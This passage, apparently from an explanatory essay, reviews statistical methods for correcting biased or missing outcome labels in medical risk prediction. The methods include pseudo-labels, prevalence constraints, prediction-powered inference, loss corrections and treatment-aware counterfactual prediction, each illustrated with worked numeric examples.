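In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens propose an algorithm for selective labels, which are missing for patients who were never tested. It keeps the results of tested patients and gives each untested patient a provisional label, the current model's estimate of her risk. It then retrains the model on both kinds of label, updates the provisional ones and repeats until they stabilize. On simulated data and in a sepsis task, this narrowed the difference in performance between groups without lowering AUROC. The algorithm assumes that the recorded features explain who was tested. If doctors also relied on signs missing from the record, it will overestimate the risk of patients who looked well but whose records resemble those of tested patients.

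Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) allow for unrecorded information in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*. The data alone then fit too many explanations, so they add two constraints from medical knowledge. The first fixes the overall prevalence of the disease. The second assumes that doctors' testing decisions follow risk, except for a few specified features, such as age, where screening rules may depart from it.

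With the prevalence constraint, the estimated risk for untested people depends heavily on the prevalence figure used. In the earlier example, doctors tested 1,000 of the 10,000 people in group B and found 500 cases of kidney disease. If outside research finds that 10% of the group is ill, the other 500 cases must be among the 9,000 untested people, whose average risk is 5.6%. If the research is wrong and the true figure is 8%, their average risk is only 3.3%. A developer would need a reliable prevalence estimate for the same population, and for each group in it if prevalence differs between groups.

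Balachandar and colleagues applied their model to breast cancer. Its risk estimates predicted diagnoses, and the testing pattern it inferred matched known screening policy. These results are encouraging, but diagnoses are an incomplete check on the risk estimates for people who were never tested.

### A small sample with reference measurements

Prediction-powered inference needs no theory about why the proxy is wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for researchers who have a proxy for everyone and the reference standard for a few, although survey statisticians have combined cheap and expensive measurements in this way since the 1930s. To estimate an average, it takes three steps:

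1. Calculate the average of the proxy in the full dataset.
2. In the sample, subtract the average of the proxy from the average of the reference standard.
3. Add this difference to the average from the full dataset.

Suppose a hospital has records for 100,000 people like those in group B, and 6.9% of them have a kidney diagnosis. It invites a random 1,000 of them for laboratory tests. In this sample, 7.0% have a diagnosis but 10.1% have the disease, a difference of 3.1 percentage points. Adding this difference to the 6.9% gives a corrected estimate of 10.0% for all 100,000.

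The sample alone would have given 10.1%, so the benefit of adding the records is greater precision. With 1,000 tests, the standard error of the sample rate is 0.95 percentage points. The standard error of the corrected estimate depends on how much the difference between record and test varies from person to person. With a detection rate of 60% and a specificity of 99%, the record and test disagree for only 4.9% of people, and the standard error is 0.70 points. The hospital would need about 1,850 tests to match that precision without the records.

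A poor proxy can make the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. If the diagnosis were assigned by coin toss, the standard error would rise to 1.84 points, nearly twice that of the sample alone. Later versions therefore use the data to set the proxy's weight, which is close to zero when the proxy is uninformative. Salerno and colleagues note that these gains hold in theory for large samples, and cite Mani and colleagues (2025), who show that the gains may not appear in small ones.

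The same approach corrects regression coefficients. Researchers estimate the coefficients using the proxy in the full dataset, then add the difference between the reference and proxy coefficients in the sample that has both measurements. Salerno and colleagues tested this on Florida voter records by estimating the share of each racial group that voted in 2008. The proxy was race guessed from surnames, and the reference was self-reported race, which they used for only 20% of voters.

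| Group | Error using surnames | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.96 points | 0.02 points |
| Black | 0.10 points | 0.18 points |
| Hispanic | 0.54 points | 0.05 points |
| Asian | 0.31 points | 0.13 points |
| Other | 1.71 points | 0.58 points |

The correction reduced the error for four of the five groups. For Black voters, the error was already tiny, and noise in the sample made it slightly larger.

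They used a related method to correct the BMI regressions. The 2017–2018 round of NHANES included DXA scans and the 2021–2023 round did not, so they used the earlier round to correct regressions on both. The corrected results agreed more closely with DXA, but this is weaker evidence than the voter results because the comparison figures came from the same scans used to make the correction. The correction also assumes that the relation between BMI and body fat was the same before and after the pandemic.

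The method would fail if testing were selective. If the hospital saved money by using laboratory tests its doctors had already ordered, recorded diagnoses would agree almost perfectly with test results, because doctors record most of the disease these tests reveal. The correction would be close to zero, and the estimate would stay near 6.9%.

### From a corrected rate to a better model

The simplest way to use an accurate rate of illness for group B in a model is to rescale the predictions for that group. If there are no false positives and doctors detect 60% of the group's cases, dividing each prediction by 0.6 gives the right average, although the rate does not show which members of the group are ill.

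Natarajan and colleagues proposed a more general method in 2013, which changes the training itself. A model learns by minimizing a penalty for wrong predictions. Let L1 be the penalty if the patient is ill and L0 the penalty if she is healthy. The method replaces them with:

penalty for a recorded case = (c × L1 − (1 − s) × L0) / (s + c − 1)

penalty for no diagnosis = (s × L0 − (1 − c) × L1) / (s + c − 1)

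If records capture 60% of ill patients and contain no false positives, each recorded case counts as 1.67 ill patients minus 0.67 healthy ones. For every 100 ill patients, the 60 recorded cases then count as 100 ill patients minus 40 healthy ones. The subtracted 40 cancel the 40 ill patients wrongly labelled healthy, so on average the model trains as if every label were correct.

Both methods can fail badly if the detection rate varies within the group. In the earlier example, the half of group B with unusual symptoms had a true risk of 12% but a recorded risk of 4.8%, and the half with typical symptoms had a true risk of 8% but a recorded risk of 7.2%. Dividing both recorded risks by the group's overall detection rate of 60% gives 8% for the first half and 12% for the second. The group's average is then correct, but the estimates for the two halves are reversed. A developer would need a detection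 rate for each half, and therefore a larger reference sample.

### When treatment changes both the outcome and the label

The methods described so far treat a label's error rates as fixed, but the decision that a model informs can change them. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the cost study's data, comparing patients inside and outside the care management program. Among patients without high medical need, 64% of those in the program had high costs, compared with 37% of those outside it. Among patients with high need, 13% of those in the program had low costs, compared with 39% of those outside it.

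Closer supervision could explain this, since enrolled patients see more clinicians and have higher costs than other patients with the same level of need. But the hospital enrolled many of them because it expected their care to be expensive, so selection may account for part of the difference.

A hospital deciding whom to enroll in a program wants to know each patient's risk without it. To estimate this, Guerdan and colleagues first weight the untreated patients to resemble the whole population, so that an untreated patient who had an 80% chance of treatment counts five times. They then apply Natarajan and colleagues' penalties with error rates specific to untreated patients. The weighting works only if the record contains everything that affected both treatment and outcome, and if every kind of patient had some chance of going untreated.

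If nobody has measured the error rates, one proposed method estimates them from "anchors", which are facts about the true risk. If some patients certainly have no risk, the lowest probability of a positive label that the model predicts must be the false-positive rate. If some are certain to be ill, the highest must be the detection rate. A known overall prevalence can replace either anchor.

They tested the method on simulated patients, for whom the true outcome without treatment was known. The table gives the share of patients each model classified correctly.

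| Model | Label misses 40% of cases | 20% errors of both kinds | 40% of healthy patients labeled ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54% | 55% | 47% |
| True outcomes, but ignores treatment | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| Accounts for treatment, not label error | 51% | 75% | 62% |
| Both corrections, estimated error rates | 69% | 67% | 65% |
| Both corrections, known error rates | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| True outcomes without treatment | 77% | 77% | 77% |

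When the label erred in one direction, handling only one of the problems left the model far from the best achievable result. When the label's false-positive and false-negative rates were equal, correcting the labels did not help. Such errors pull every risk toward 50% but never across it, so they don't change which patients a model classifies as ill at a 50% cut-off.

Estimating the error rates reduced accuracy in this simulation, even though the anchors held exactly. They did not hold exactly in data from an Oregon lottery for public health insurance. Guerdan and colleagues altered the labels of 12,994 participants at known rates and tried to recover the effect of winning on diagnoses of chronic illness. Nobody's true risk was above about 85%, so assuming that someone was certain to be ill gave the wrong detection rate and a poor estimate of the effect. Combining a zero-risk anchor with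 the known prevalence worked well. In practice, a developer could not check whether anyone was certain to be ill, because that requires the true outcomes.

The method also assumes that error rates are the same for all patients who receive the same treatment. Guerdan and colleagues concede that this is unreasonable for the cost label, whose errors depend on race, and suggest combining their method with one that uses separate error rates for each group. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tasks in which the decision affects the outcome from tasks in which it does not. A model that detects fractures on existing X-rays does not need the treatment correction, but one that predicts next year's hospital stays usually does.

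### Correcting a label or collecting a better one

The simple remedy in the cost study had a stronger result than any correction described here. Replacing the cost label with an index of cost and health removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients. This change required no estimate of error rates, but it did require a second measure of health that was already in the data, and a judgment that this measure was closer to what the program needed.

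Collecting a better label also lets researchers check whether a correction worked. Most of the evidence that corrections work comes from data where researchers knew the true values from blood tests in NHANES, voters' own answers or simulation. A hospital that has only its own diagnoses can apply the same formulas but cannot tell whether they helped. A good correction would even look like an error if the hospital measured it against those diagnoses.

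Corrections that rely on a detection rate also go out of date when that rate changes, a problem that better labels avoid. If a hospital begins screening group B and the group's detection rate rises from 60% to 85%, its recorded prevalence rises from 6% to 8.5%, while its true prevalence stays at 10%. A developer who retrained the model and still divided its predictions by 0.6 would then predict an average risk of about 14%.

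Their drawback is cost. Training a complex model may take many thousands of cases, and at a prevalence of 10%, a random sample of 1,000 people contains only about 100 cases. That is too few to learn subtle patterns but enough to estimate an overall detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. A sensible compromise is to pay for a random reference sample with enough people from each group, use part of it to correct a model trained on the full records, and use the rest to test the result. If an existing label is close to the construct, as the health index is, switching to that label costs even less.

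Some constructs, such as endometriosis, have no reference standard suitable for use on a random sample. Developers can still show how much their estimates depend on their assumptions. Suppose the recorded rates are 9% in group A and 6% in group B, with no false positives. If doctors detect between 80% and 95% of cases in group A, the true rate there is between 9.5% and 11.3%. If they detect between 50% and 80% in group B, the true rate there is between 7.5% and 12%. The ranges overlap, so developers cannot tell from these records which group has the higher true rate.
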